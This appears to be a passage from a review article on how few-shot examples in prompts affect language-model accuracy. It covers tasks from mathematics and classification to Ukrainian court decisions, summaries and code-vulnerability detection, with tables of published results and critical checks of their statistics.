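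Short worked solutions in a prompt can lead a model to write short solutions of its own, which may be too short for a hard problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, and its developers switched to zero-shot prompts for those. They counted a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, because single attempts from base models vary a lot and often have format errors. The switch suited only some models. Without examples, two base models from Alibaba and Nvidia could solve difficult problems, though rarely, while GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse. Cheng and colleagues saw examples have a similar effect on Ministral 8B, which they believe overfitted to the simple reasoning in them.

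Worked solutions can also carry knowledge that an instruction to reason step by step does not bring out. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested this on predicting dementia from patients' medical histories. It scores how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every patient with the disease ranks above every patient without it.

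| Prompt | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.552 |
| Zero-shot with step-by-step reasoning | 0.563 |
| The same, with worked examples | 0.648 |

The examples also changed what the model wrote about. In an analysis of Qwen3-8B, 99% of replies mentioned evidence from cognitive tests when the prompt included examples, compared with 70% when it didn't. The share mentioning neurological signs or delirium rose from 13% to 80%. Without examples, the model's predicted risk never went above 0.35, so it identified no patient as likely to have the disease. With examples, it correctly identified three.

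A score of 0.648 is still weak, and we would need to test a prompt with the same patients and bare labels to tell how much the written reasoning contributed. Every recent model has seen huge numbers of worked arithmetic problems but far fewer worked assessments of dementia risk, which could explain the gain on this task. The same written explanations were useful in the prompt even though fine-tuning the model on them had failed.

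### Reasoning models

Training leads a reasoning model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A bare answer in an example resembles the model's final reply, which comes after the reasoning, so it does not necessarily make the model skip the steps, as it can with an ordinary model. A worked solution may be shorter or worse than the reasoning the model would produce without it.

The best-known warning against examples comes from DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company released in January 2025. The paper states that few-shot prompts consistently made R1's results worse and recommends describing the problem and the output format directly. For several benchmarks that normally include examples, DeepSeek rewrote the prompts without them. The warning is therefore based on the developers' experience, and the paper's main scores can't show how much worse the results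 were with examples.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a Microsoft study of medical exam questions, had already found that examples lowered the scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The earlier GPT-4 had reached its best results on such questions with Medprompt, a method that adds similar solved questions with written reasoning to the prompt. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4 did with Medprompt.

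*From Harm to Help* (2025) examines individual replies and describes two ways examples can fail. When an example shares many words with the question, a model may treat the two as the same problem and copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion. A model may also fail to apply a useful idea from an example to a problem that looks different.

The paper's illustration of copying is less clear than it seems. The example problem was to form two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 that differ as little as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new question was about a number made from the digits 1 to 8 that is divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, which the paper presents as a misapplied idea.

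If the number uses each digit once, however, that conclusion is correct:

1. The eight digits add up to 36.
2. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11.
3. Two whole numbers that add up to 36 differ by an even number, so the difference is 0 or 22.
4. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10.

Both sums are therefore 18. The model may have borrowed the number without a reason, and it also had to make the last digit even, but this step caused no error. Copying from similar-looking examples may well be a problem, but a count of how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one would be better evidence than this case.

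By contrast, *Innate Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that, in most settings, both step-by-step instructions and worked examples improved the performance of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from less overthinking, because the examples led the models to spend fewer steps rechecking themselves. One worked example generally did better than several.

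These results may be compatible. A worked solution can lead a model to reason more briefly, which helps a small model that repeats itself and hurts a strong one that uses long reasoning well. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments differ in model, task and choice of examples, and none varies only the model's tendency to overthink.

Reasoning may also reduce the need for examples by helping a model use the instructions. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations* (2026) measures how many examples a written task description is worth. Every language model it tested made far less use of a very specific description than an ideal Bayesian learner would when answering without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal learner's error with reasoning.

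Examples keep one function even then, which is to show whether the description is right. The paper proves that if there is any fixed chance that a description is irrelevant, its value has a ceiling, no matter how specific it is. Suppose 90% of descriptions are correct, and an example has a probability of 0.05 if this one is correct and 0.5 if it isn't. After that single example, the probability that the description is correct is

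0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.47,

and after a second such example it is 0.08. These numbers are invented, but the paper tested a similar case in which one description in ten was irrelevant. The three models it ran with reasoning relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it.

### Rules that appear only in the examples

Examples look dispensable in school mathematics because the question contains everything needed to answer it. But the model needs examples when the rule appears nowhere else, as when a prompt shows several strings with their transformed versions and then a new string to transform.

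Writing out the reasoning can lower accuracy on such tasks. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning for 16 models on nine datasets of this kind, and direct answers were consistently better. The paper's explanation is that models are poor at stating the rule in words and tend to apply a wrong rule once they have written it down. The written reasoning also puts more text between the examples and the answer, which weakens the model's ability to continue the pattern without stating it. Answer-only examples would be the better choice here, although they lower accuracy on the pencil problem.

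Examples can correct another problem with long reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) collected tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one, a model predicts students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the most useful fact, but with more reasoning some models shifted towards misleading ones that seemed plausible, such as sleep and stress. Adding examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this by showing which facts went with high grades. The models could not have worked out this label information by reasoning about the question alone.

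Newer models can pick up rules from examples without writing any reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. Each prompt listed a random walk through an invented map whose places were named after fruits, and the model had to name the place two steps to the right of a given one. The added instruction was only to complete the pattern and reply with one of the listed fruits, without an explanation. Reasoning was off for GPT and Qwen and set to low for Gemini, and replies were limited to 16 tokens.

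All three models improved substantially as the number of examples rose from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. With 300 test items for each score, the margin of error at 80% is about 4.5 percentage points, so gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The closed models did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled. A model could also improve by learning which fruits are never the answer, but shuffling the walk leaves that clue in place, so the models must have used the map.

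Cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy for some models and some maps. So direct answers aren't always better when a rule appears only in examples, although the results of *The Curse of CoT* might suggest they are. The newer models may be better at putting such a rule into words, but the two studies use different tasks, and neither compares old and new models on the same task.

### What the developers recommend

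OpenAI gives the most cautious advice about examples. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o-series reasoning models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if the output has more complex requirements. It warns that mismatches between examples and instructions may produce poor results, and an example with a bare answer creates such a mismatch when the instructions ask for reasoning. The guide also advises against telling these models to think step by step, because they already do so internally.

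For the GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends removing repeated examples and keeping those that reflect a product requirement or "correct a measured gap". It reports that shorter system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests. Those prompts also had fewer repeated instructions and simpler tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to removing examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, has no advice on few-shot examples.

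Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, is more positive, describing examples as one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. It recommends varied examples that cover unusual cases, so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. An article on Anthropic's site, *Best practices for prompt engineering*, adds that examples aren't always necessary and that newer Claude models pay very close attention to the details of the examples they are given.

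Anthropic advises developers to write each reasoning example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, and reports that such examples shape the model's own thinking. But it also says that a general instruction to think thoroughly often works better than a hand-written plan, because Claude's reasoning frequently goes beyond what a person would prescribe. A worked solution is a hand-written plan for one problem, so the two pieces of advice conflict when the problems are hard.

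Google recommends examples most strongly. Its *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including them, says prompts without them are likely to be less effective, and even allows developers to remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, by contrast, tells developers always to accompany examples with clear instructions. This advice agrees better with the experiments on stated rules, since a single bare answer can fit many different rules. Google also cautions that too many examples can make the model overfit to them.

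Google's guide shows one question with and without examples, and the model switches to the shorter of two explanations once the examples favour short ones. But none of these guides includes measured scores for such a comparison, so they are better evidence of what developers have found useful than of how large the effect is. They also cover tasks such as writing and data extraction, where the form of the output matters more than in mathematics. On the newest models, an answer-only example is less likely to remove the reasoning entirely. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI tells developers who ran earlier models with reasoning off to use the low setting on GPT-6.2.

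For a particular task, the most useful advice is the procedure in OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6. The developer starts from a prompt that works, removes one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and reruns the same tests. Rerunning them without the examples measures how much the examples help or hurt on the developer's own task.

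## How far the type of task predicts the effect

Rerunning a test without the examples takes time and labelled data, and a rule based on the type of task would save both. Some results look like such a rule. In DEEPSEA, for instance, three examples hurt mathematics and helped question answering. But tasks of one type also tend to share other features, and these may produce the effect:

- What the instruction leaves open.
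- Room, the gap between the zero-shot score and a perfect one.
- Length of the examples, from a few dozen tokens for a news item to thousands for a court decision.
- Steps in the answer.

If these features matter more than the type, the effect should vary widely within one type, and in classification it does. Batorski and Swoboda (2025), in *PIAST*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B a hand-written instruction for each of seven classification tests, and then the same instruction with examples. The model wrote the examples itself, and a program kept or replaced them depending on how much they helped on training items. These are the accuracies in percent on five of the tests:

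| Test | Instruction only | With the first examples written | With selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence subjective or objective? | 58.0 | 59.5 | 81.0 |
| What kind of answer does a question need? | 69.2 | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| News topic | 82.3 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| Film review, positive or negative | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Film review, five grades | 52.3 | 49.8 | 53.3 |

All five tests have short inputs and need no written steps, yet the gain from selected examples ranges from 1 to 23 points. The wording of the instruction explains this range better than the room above the zero-shot score, since the five-grade test had the most room and gained the least. On the subjectivity test, a different hand-written instruction scored 68.1% without examples, so the original one had left out something useful. The selected examples probably supplied it, while the first ones written did not. On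 the five-grade test, a few examples are less likely to show the boundary between "positive" and "very positive".

### Seven models on 273 court decisions

Ovcharov compared three tasks using the same seven hosted models and the same 273 Ukrainian court decisions. The models did each task with an instruction only and then with three examples. The tasks were to name the type of case (civil, criminal, commercial or administrative), name the outcome, and list in JSON every law and article the decision cites. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and F1 for the third, without and then with examples.

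| Model | Case type | Case outcome | Cited laws (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.9 → 92.7 | 91.2 → 91.9 | 0.487 → 0.486 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 98.9 → 94.5 | 96.0 → 83.2 | 0.543 → 0.547 |
| Nova Pro | 98.2 → 92.3 | 92.3 → 92.7 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.4 → 98.5 | 93.8 → 67.8 | 0.463 → 0.458 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.6 → 94.9 | 91.6 → 85.3 | 0.561 → 0.560 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2 → 95.2 | 86.8 → 89.7 | 0.514 → 0.515 |
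| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 → 96.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 0.604 → 0.606 |

On case type, the effects ran from −6.2 to +1.5 pp. The models had almost no room to improve, and the larger losses are too big to be due to chance. Maverick made only three errors without examples and got 17 fewer decisions right with them. Even if the examples corrected all three errors and made 20 correct answers wrong, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

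On case outcome, the effects ranged from −26.0 to +2.9 percentage points. Four models lost accuracy on case type and four on case outcome, but only Nemotron and Mistral lost accuracy on both. Maverick and Nova Pro lost about 6 points on case type and nothing on outcome, while Llama 3.3 70B gained slightly on case type and lost 8.8 points on outcome.

Of the 273 decisions, 230 have the outcome "granted", so always answering "granted" would score 84.2%. That is better than Nemotron, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B did with examples. Nemotron's drop in score may look larger than it is, because Ovcharov used the model as the tiebreaker on 68 decisions with disputed labels, which could favour its zero-shot answers over its few-shot ones.

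When models extracted the cited laws, examples changed no model's F1 score by more than 0.005. Ovcharov suggests that the examples may have added nothing because the instruction already set out the JSON format. The scores also had less room to rise than it appears, because Ovcharov compared the models' answers with an incomplete list extracted by a simple program. In a check on 30 decisions, this list missed about 45% of the citations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found, and Claude's own list would have scored only 0.66 against it. Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.604, was already close to the score a careful reader could get.

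### The 26-point loss

Ovcharov chose the three outcome examples from the rarer classes where possible, so the prompt may have contained no decisions labelled "granted". That could have led the models to predict "granted" too rarely. To test this, Ovcharov gave the two models with the largest losses five examples in roughly natural proportions, four granted and one denied.

| Model | No examples | Three examples from rarer classes | Five examples in natural proportions |
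|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0% | 83.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 67.8% | 67.4% |

The natural proportions did not help, and Qwen3 235B's loss was 26.4 pp instead of 26.0. A score of 67.4% means 89 errors, but only 43 decisions had an outcome other than "granted", so the model must have missed at least 46 granted decisions despite reading four examples with that label. Anchoring on the most frequent label would have made it answer "granted" more often. Replies that the parser could not read would fit this pattern, but Ovcharov gives no valid-output rates for the study.

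Rewording the prompt did not remove the loss either. Ovcharov ran Qwen3 235B with examples and three versions of the instructions:

| Instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|
| Original Ukrainian | 49.1% |
| English | 60.1% |
| Longer Ukrainian, with numbered options | 60.1% |

The original Ukrainian version should reproduce the main result of 67.8%, but it scored 49.1%. The paper does not explain this difference of 51 decisions. Chance is an unlikely cause because the models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable token.

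Because of this gap, the results for the other two versions depend on which score they are compared with. English instructions recover some of the loss compared with 49.1%, as Ovcharov argues, but make it worse compared with 67.8%. Every version scored at least 26 points below the zero-shot prompt, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain by almost 20 points. Its cause is also unknown. Ovcharov's explanation is that the Ukrainian examples themselves interfere, but this was not tested with examples in any other language.

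The effects reported for legal text also differ between papers. Ovcharov's tokenizer study cites the court study as the source of its seven figures, but five of them don't match the court study's outcome results. The tokenizer study gives −6.6 pp for Qwen3 32B, where the court study has +2.9, and +0.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, where the court study has −8.8.

### Two tests with the same name

In the comparison of 12 downloadable models, Ovcharov also tested "case outcome" and found a small gain on average. The two tests have little in common beyond the name:

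| | Court study | 12-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | The full decision, including the ruling | The facts only, cut to 1,500 characters |
| Outcomes | 4 | 7 |
| Share of the most common outcome | 84% | 14% |
| Examples | 3 | Cut to 300 characters each |
| Accuracy without examples | 87% to 96% | 20% to 39% |
| Average effect | −7.1 pp | +3.4 pp |

A model given the full decision has to find the answer in the text, while one given only the facts has to predict what the court decided. Prediction is much harder, and a model could follow the instructions perfectly and still fail at it.

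The 12-model comparison used this prediction task alongside the Ukrainian news sentences from SIB-200. DeepSeek R1 14B and Falcon Mamba 7B are missing from the table because their replies were invalid. The other ten models had these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | News, no examples | News, with examples | Outcome, no examples | Outcome, with examples | Effect on news | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
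| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 54.4 | 29.6 | 34.7 | +47.5 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 73.0 | 24.0 | 33.7 | +37.3 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | 75.0 | 37.8 | 37.2 | +35.0 | −0.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 | 58.3 | 20.4 | 30.1 | +29.4 | +9.7 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 | 77.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 | +26.0 | +1.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 | +26.0 | +1.0 |
| Granite 8B | 33.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 33.2 | +23.5 | +3.1 |
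| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 40.3 | +14.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 | 59.3 | 36.7 | 41.3 | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 55.9 | 35.7 | 34.7 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

The average effect of few-shot examples was +23.9 percentage points on news and +3.4 on outcomes. Eight of the ten news effects are statistically significant, but only two of the outcome effects are. Ovcharov writes that every model that improved on news improved less on legal text, but Gemma 3 12B did the opposite.

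Part of the gain on the news task probably comes from examples showing models what form their replies should take. This is clearest for Mistral 7B, which scored 6.9% without examples, below the 14.3% expected from guessing. On the outcome task, even without examples, it scored twice the guessing rate, so it could already reply in the right form, and examples raised its score by only 5.1 percentage points. Without Mistral 7B, the average gain on the news task is still 21.3 points.

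With examples, all ten models scored between 54% and 77% on news, whatever their zero-shot scores. Models with lower zero-shot scores gained more (r = −0.84). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that room for improvement matters. The gain is calculated by subtracting the zero-shot score, so a low score automatically makes the gain larger, and a similar correlation would appear even if the scores with and without examples were unrelated.

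On outcomes, the models could have gained over 60 points but gained almost none of them. This may be because the examples were cut to 300 characters. By Ovcharov's measurements, that is about 40 Ukrainian words, from texts that typically run to 5,000 characters or more. Forty words can name the parties and the dispute but rarely show why the court decided as it did, so the examples gave the label names but hardly any information about which cases get which label. Ovcharov acknowledges that the cut may have reduced the benefit. The gap between 23.9 and 3.4 points therefore can't be attributed to the difference between news and law.

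Even within a single task, how much room examples have to improve accuracy depends on which documents are in the test. In a separate run of the court study that gave no examples, Nemotron Super 3 named the outcome correctly for 90.5% of decisions from 2008 to 2013 but only 61.3% of those from 2022 onwards, when Russia's full-scale invasion had brought new kinds of case to the courts.

### The same task with opposite signs

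In two studies, Ovcharov had Llama 3.3 70B sort the same 204 Ukrainian news sentences by topic. Examples raised its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points (seven sentences) when he ran it through Amazon's hosted service. They lowered it by 2.5 points (five sentences) when he ran it on machines he rented, with the weights compressed to 4 bits each. Neither difference is statistically significant. The change in setup may have reversed the effect, or the true effect may be close to zero in both cases. Either way, a single run of this kind can't show whether examples help this model on this task.

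On English news, as Dwivedi and Soni found, examples hurt this model badly but greatly helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The smaller model started with a far lower score, so it had more room to improve, which could explain that contrast. Room to improve can't explain the results in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which gave base models worked examples for school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical calculations (MedCalc) and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right.

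| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, with examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 79.1 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |

On GSM8K, the two models that were already near 98% lost a little and the weakest gained 17 points, as we would expect if room for improvement determined the effect. On the medical problems, all five models had at least 30 points of room for improvement, but only the three Qwen models gained, by 9 to 20 points. The other two lost 16 to 17 points.

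The effect also depends on how the model was trained. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text, giving them four and eight examples. Instruction-tuned models gained little, while some base models gained more than 10 points on the same tasks.

### Grammar questions

Models have a lot of room to improve on grammar tests, but a few examples can do little to raise their scores. Ovcharov's tokenizer study used 347 multiple-choice questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling, three of which served as the examples in the few-shot prompt. The last column shows how examples affected the same seven hosted models on Ukrainian news topics.

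| Model | Grammar, no examples | Grammar, with examples | Effect (pp) | Effect on news topics (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.3% | 53.2% | −4.2 | −7.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 51.0% | 49.4% | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| Nova Pro | 42.9% | 41.6% | −1.4 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.1% | 44.2% | +2.1 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.6% | 31.7% | −2.9 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 36.9% | +3.5 | +3.4 |
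| Nemotron Super 3 | 27.7% | 36.3% | +8.7 | +8.3 |

Four models scored lower with examples and three scored higher, with an average change of +0.6 percentage points. Three solved questions can show that the answer is a letter, which the instruction already specifies, but they can't teach the rules behind the other 344. With this many questions, a single score of 40% is uncertain by about ±5 percentage points, and only Nemotron's gain is clearly larger than that. Its zero-shot score was barely above guessing, so the examples may have corrected the format of its replies.

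Nemotron gained more than 8 points on both grammar and news, but lost 4.4 on case type and 12.8 on case outcome. By my calculation from the published figures, the task accounts for about 25% of the variation in the 28 effects (seven models on these four tasks), compared with about 11% expected by chance. The model accounts for 9%, less than expected by chance. The rest comes from particular combinations of model and task, and Qwen3 235B's loss on case outcome alone makes up 45% of the total variation.

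Examples were more useful on a language question that depends on a technical term. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether three models could tell if a verb phrase is a light verb construction, such as "take a walk", where the verb adds little meaning. Without examples, the models tended to answer no every time. Examples of both light verb constructions and other phrases mostly stopped this, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 14B reached 84% and 86%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 67% because it then answered yes too often, getting 88% of the real constructions right but only 51% of the random phrases.

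### Summaries

Summaries have no fixed set of labels, so examples mainly show length and style. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz, 2025) compared several zero-shot prompts with prompts containing one to seven examples. It tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on chats, scientific papers and two collections of news articles. The table shows the score with seven examples minus the score of the best zero-shot prompt, in points of ROUGE-1, the single-word counterpart of ROUGE-L.

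| Model | Chats | CNN/Daily Mail news | Newsroom news | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +4.7 | +1.8 | +3.9 | −9.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | +3.1 | +1.6 | +2.3 | −8.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.2 | +2.8 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +6.3 | −3.0 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +7.1 | −0.6 | −2.3 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −11.9 | −8.3 | −14.7 | −10.5 |

The Newsroom figures exclude one zero-shot prompt because its published ROUGE scores are identical to those for the CNN/Daily Mail articles, which must be a copying error.

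Few-shot examples improved five of the six models' summaries of chats. Long and colleagues had attributed a similar gain on the same collection to the casual style of the reference summaries, which an instruction to summarize does not specify. Results were mixed on news, and the two smaller Llama models scored 8 to 10 points lower with examples on scientific papers.

Length is a likely reason for the losses on papers. The papers average 4,938 words, and Llama 2 accepts about 4,000 tokens, so Aly and colleagues had to cut even a single paper to fit. Adding examples leaves less room for the paper being summarized. Seven news articles with their summaries come to about 6,000 tokens, so the Llama prompts can't have contained all seven in full either, and Aly and colleagues don't say what they cut.

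Gemma 7B did worse on all four collections, but its scores were also erratic. On chats it scored 8.6 with one example, 36.1 with five and 23.3 with seven, while its best zero-shot score was 35.2. Swings this large suggest that some prompts made its replies unusable.

Examples also helped with a more specific kind of summary, the short bullet points that some journals print above a paper. Xiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning*, had ChatGPT write these from abstracts. Without examples, it roughly matched earlier systems trained on this task. With up to six, it clearly beat them on two of three datasets. Examples that shared many words with the abstract gave steadier results than random ones.

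### Security flaws in code

In vulnerability detection, a model reads code and decides whether it contains a security flaw. Lin and Mohaisen (2025), in *From Large to Mammoth*, tested open models and GPT-4 on 280 Java files, half flawed and half repaired versions of the same files, and on 200 C and C++ files. Performance varied considerably between zero-shot and few-shot prompts and between programming languages, and some configurations did no better than guessing.

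Results from other studies are just as uneven. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), examples improved one of four models, Mistral-Small-24B, and made the other three worse. However, all four did poorly, with F1 scores below 5.5%, and even the best model distinguished the flawed version of a function from the repaired one in only 5.75% of pairs. Models whose replies were more often readable still scored low, so format was not the only obstacle.

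*On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tried choosing examples that the model had repeatedly got wrong or that were similar to the program in question. Some of these methods helped, but the benefit depended on the model and the dataset. A flaw can be one missing check in a long program, and a model can learn little about such a flaw from a few other programs labeled only as vulnerable or not.

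Examples were more useful when models had to point to the flawed lines than when they had to judge a whole program. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) reports that examples cut the share of flawed lines GPT-4o missed from 57% to 43%, and the share of sound lines it wrongly flagged from 3.2% to 0.9%. Unlike a yes-or-no label for the whole program, marked lines in an example show where the flaw is.

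### Task types and the four features

The type of task predicts the number of steps better than it predicts the other three features. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning on five classification tests, using prompts without examples. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically improved results by only 1% to 3% on large models, and more elaborate methods often gave no improvement. An example with a bare label therefore does little harm in classification, even if it leads a model to skip its reasoning.

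The other three features depend on the particular test and model, as the table shows.

| Task | What the instruction leaves open | Room | Length of examples | Steps | Direction observed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Borders between topics | Large for small models, small for many large ones | Short | None | Up for most small models, mixed for large ones | Strong for small models, weak for large ones |
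| Case type | Little | 1 to 6 points | Not stated | None | Flat or down, as far as −6.2 pp | Moderate: one study, but clear losses |
| Case outcome, full decision | Little | 4 to 13 points | Not stated | One: find the ruling | Mostly down, as far as −26.0 pp | Moderate for direction, weak for size |
| Case outcome, facts only | How facts lead to outcomes | 61 to 80 points | About 40 words after cutting | Several | Slightly up on average | Weak: examples too short to explain a case |
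| Extracting cited laws | Little | Small, given the incomplete reference list | Not stated | None | No change | Moderate: one study, seven models |
| Copying answers from a passage | How much text to copy | Large | Medium | None | Up, but less with a precise instruction | Moderate: mostly older models |
| Grammar questions | Little | 43 to 72 points | Short | Few | Mixed | Weak: one small test |
| Summaries of chats | Style | No clear maximum | Short | None | Up for five of six models | Moderate: older models |
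| Summaries of news and papers | Style and length | No clear maximum | Long | None | Mixed | Weak: older models, shortened texts |
| Translation into rare languages | Script and vocabulary | Large | Short | Few | Up | Moderate: one study, ten languages |
| School mathematics, bare answers | Nothing | Small for strong models | Short | Several | Down | Moderate: instructions may also have changed |
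| School mathematics, worked solutions | Nothing | Small for strong models | Medium | Several | Flat for newer models, up for weaker ones | Strong for ordinary models |
| Security flaws in code | What counts as a flaw | Very large | Long | Several | Mixed | Weak: many models close to guessing |

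## Why the effect looks similar across languages, and where it does not

Few-shot examples that help a model on one task may hurt it on another, but the effect changes direction less often when only the language changes. A few-shot effect is stable across languages if its direction stays the same for a given model and task. For example, Nemotron Super 3 gained from examples on Ukrainian news topics, so the effect would be stable if the model also gained on Polish news topics, by any amount.

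The sign of the effect is a noisy measure when the effect is small. If examples neither help nor hurt a model, its scores with and without them will still differ by chance, and the differences in four languages will all have the same sign about one time in eight. This happens more often if the four tests use translations of the same sentences, because a model that gets a sentence right by luck in Polish is then likely to get it right in Czech too.

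### The word-forms hypothesis

In Ovcharov's study of Ukrainian court decisions, examples lowered Qwen3 235B's score on naming the outcome by 26 points, which Ovcharov attributed to the language. Ukrainian words change their endings with their role in the sentence. The word for a court, *sud*, becomes *sudu*, *sudom* or *sudi*, and adjectives and verbs vary in similar ways. Three examples can show only a few of these forms. Ovcharov hypothesized that the model narrows its attention to those forms and then handles all the others worse than it would have without examples.

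Ovcharov reached this conclusion mostly by elimination. The other two possible explanations were that the examples distorted the model's sense of how common each outcome is, and that the model tended to copy surface features such as legal phrases. Examples in natural proportions did not reduce the losses, which is evidence against the first explanation, but no experiment ruled out the second.

English instructions recovered part of Qwen3 235B's loss, which Ovcharov also took as a sign that the model had trouble reading Ukrainian. But longer instructions in Ukrainian recovered exactly as much, so the improvement didn't depend on English. Running the same task in another language would have tested the explanation directly.

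### Four Slavic languages

Ovcharov ran such a test later in 2026, though on news topics. The same seven hosted models sorted the 204 SIB-200 test sentences in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and Czech, first without examples and then with seven, one for each topic. The prompt asked for the English name of the topic and nothing else. These are the few-shot effects in percentage points:

| Model | Ukrainian | Polish | Russian | Czech | Average |
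|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | +8.3 | +15.7 | +8.8 | +9.3 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | +3.9 | +5.9 | +7.4 | +7.8 | +6.2 |
| Nova Pro | +4.4 | +5.1 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | +4.9 | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.4 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +5.0 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −4.4 | −1.0 | +2.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −7.8 | −6.3 | −15.7 | −3.8 | −8.4 |

Four models gained in every language, and Maverick lost in every language. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 gained in some languages and lost in others. If the true effects were all zero, about one of the seven models would have had the same sign in every language, but five did. This comparison is rough because of the shared sentences.

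The model accounts for 82% of the variation in these 28 effects, compared with 22% expected by chance. The language accounts for 3%, less than the 11% expected by chance. On the four Ukrainian tasks in the previous section, the model accounted for only 9%. Knowing the model therefore helps a lot in predicting the effect on this news test in a related language, but little in predicting the effect on another task in the same language.

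Ovcharov overstates the similarity by calling the pattern identical across the four languages. The paper counts only 12 of the 28 effects as significant and lists 11 of them: Nemotron and Maverick in all four languages, Qwen3 32B in Russian and Czech, and Llama 3.3 70B in Czech. Maverick's Czech loss is too small to be significant, and Llama's Czech gain of about ten sentences is significant only if the examples made no correct answer wrong. The small, steady gains of Nova Pro and Qwen3 235B are not significant in any single language.

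The size of the effect is also less stable than its sign. Maverick lost about 8 sentences in Czech and 32 in Russian.

Ovcharov argues that the results rule out two explanations, one specific to Ukrainian and one based on rich word forms in general. The results count against the first, since Maverick's loss was larger in Russian and Nemotron gained in Ukrainian. But Maverick's losses are consistent with the second, because all four languages have rich word forms and Maverick lost in all of them.

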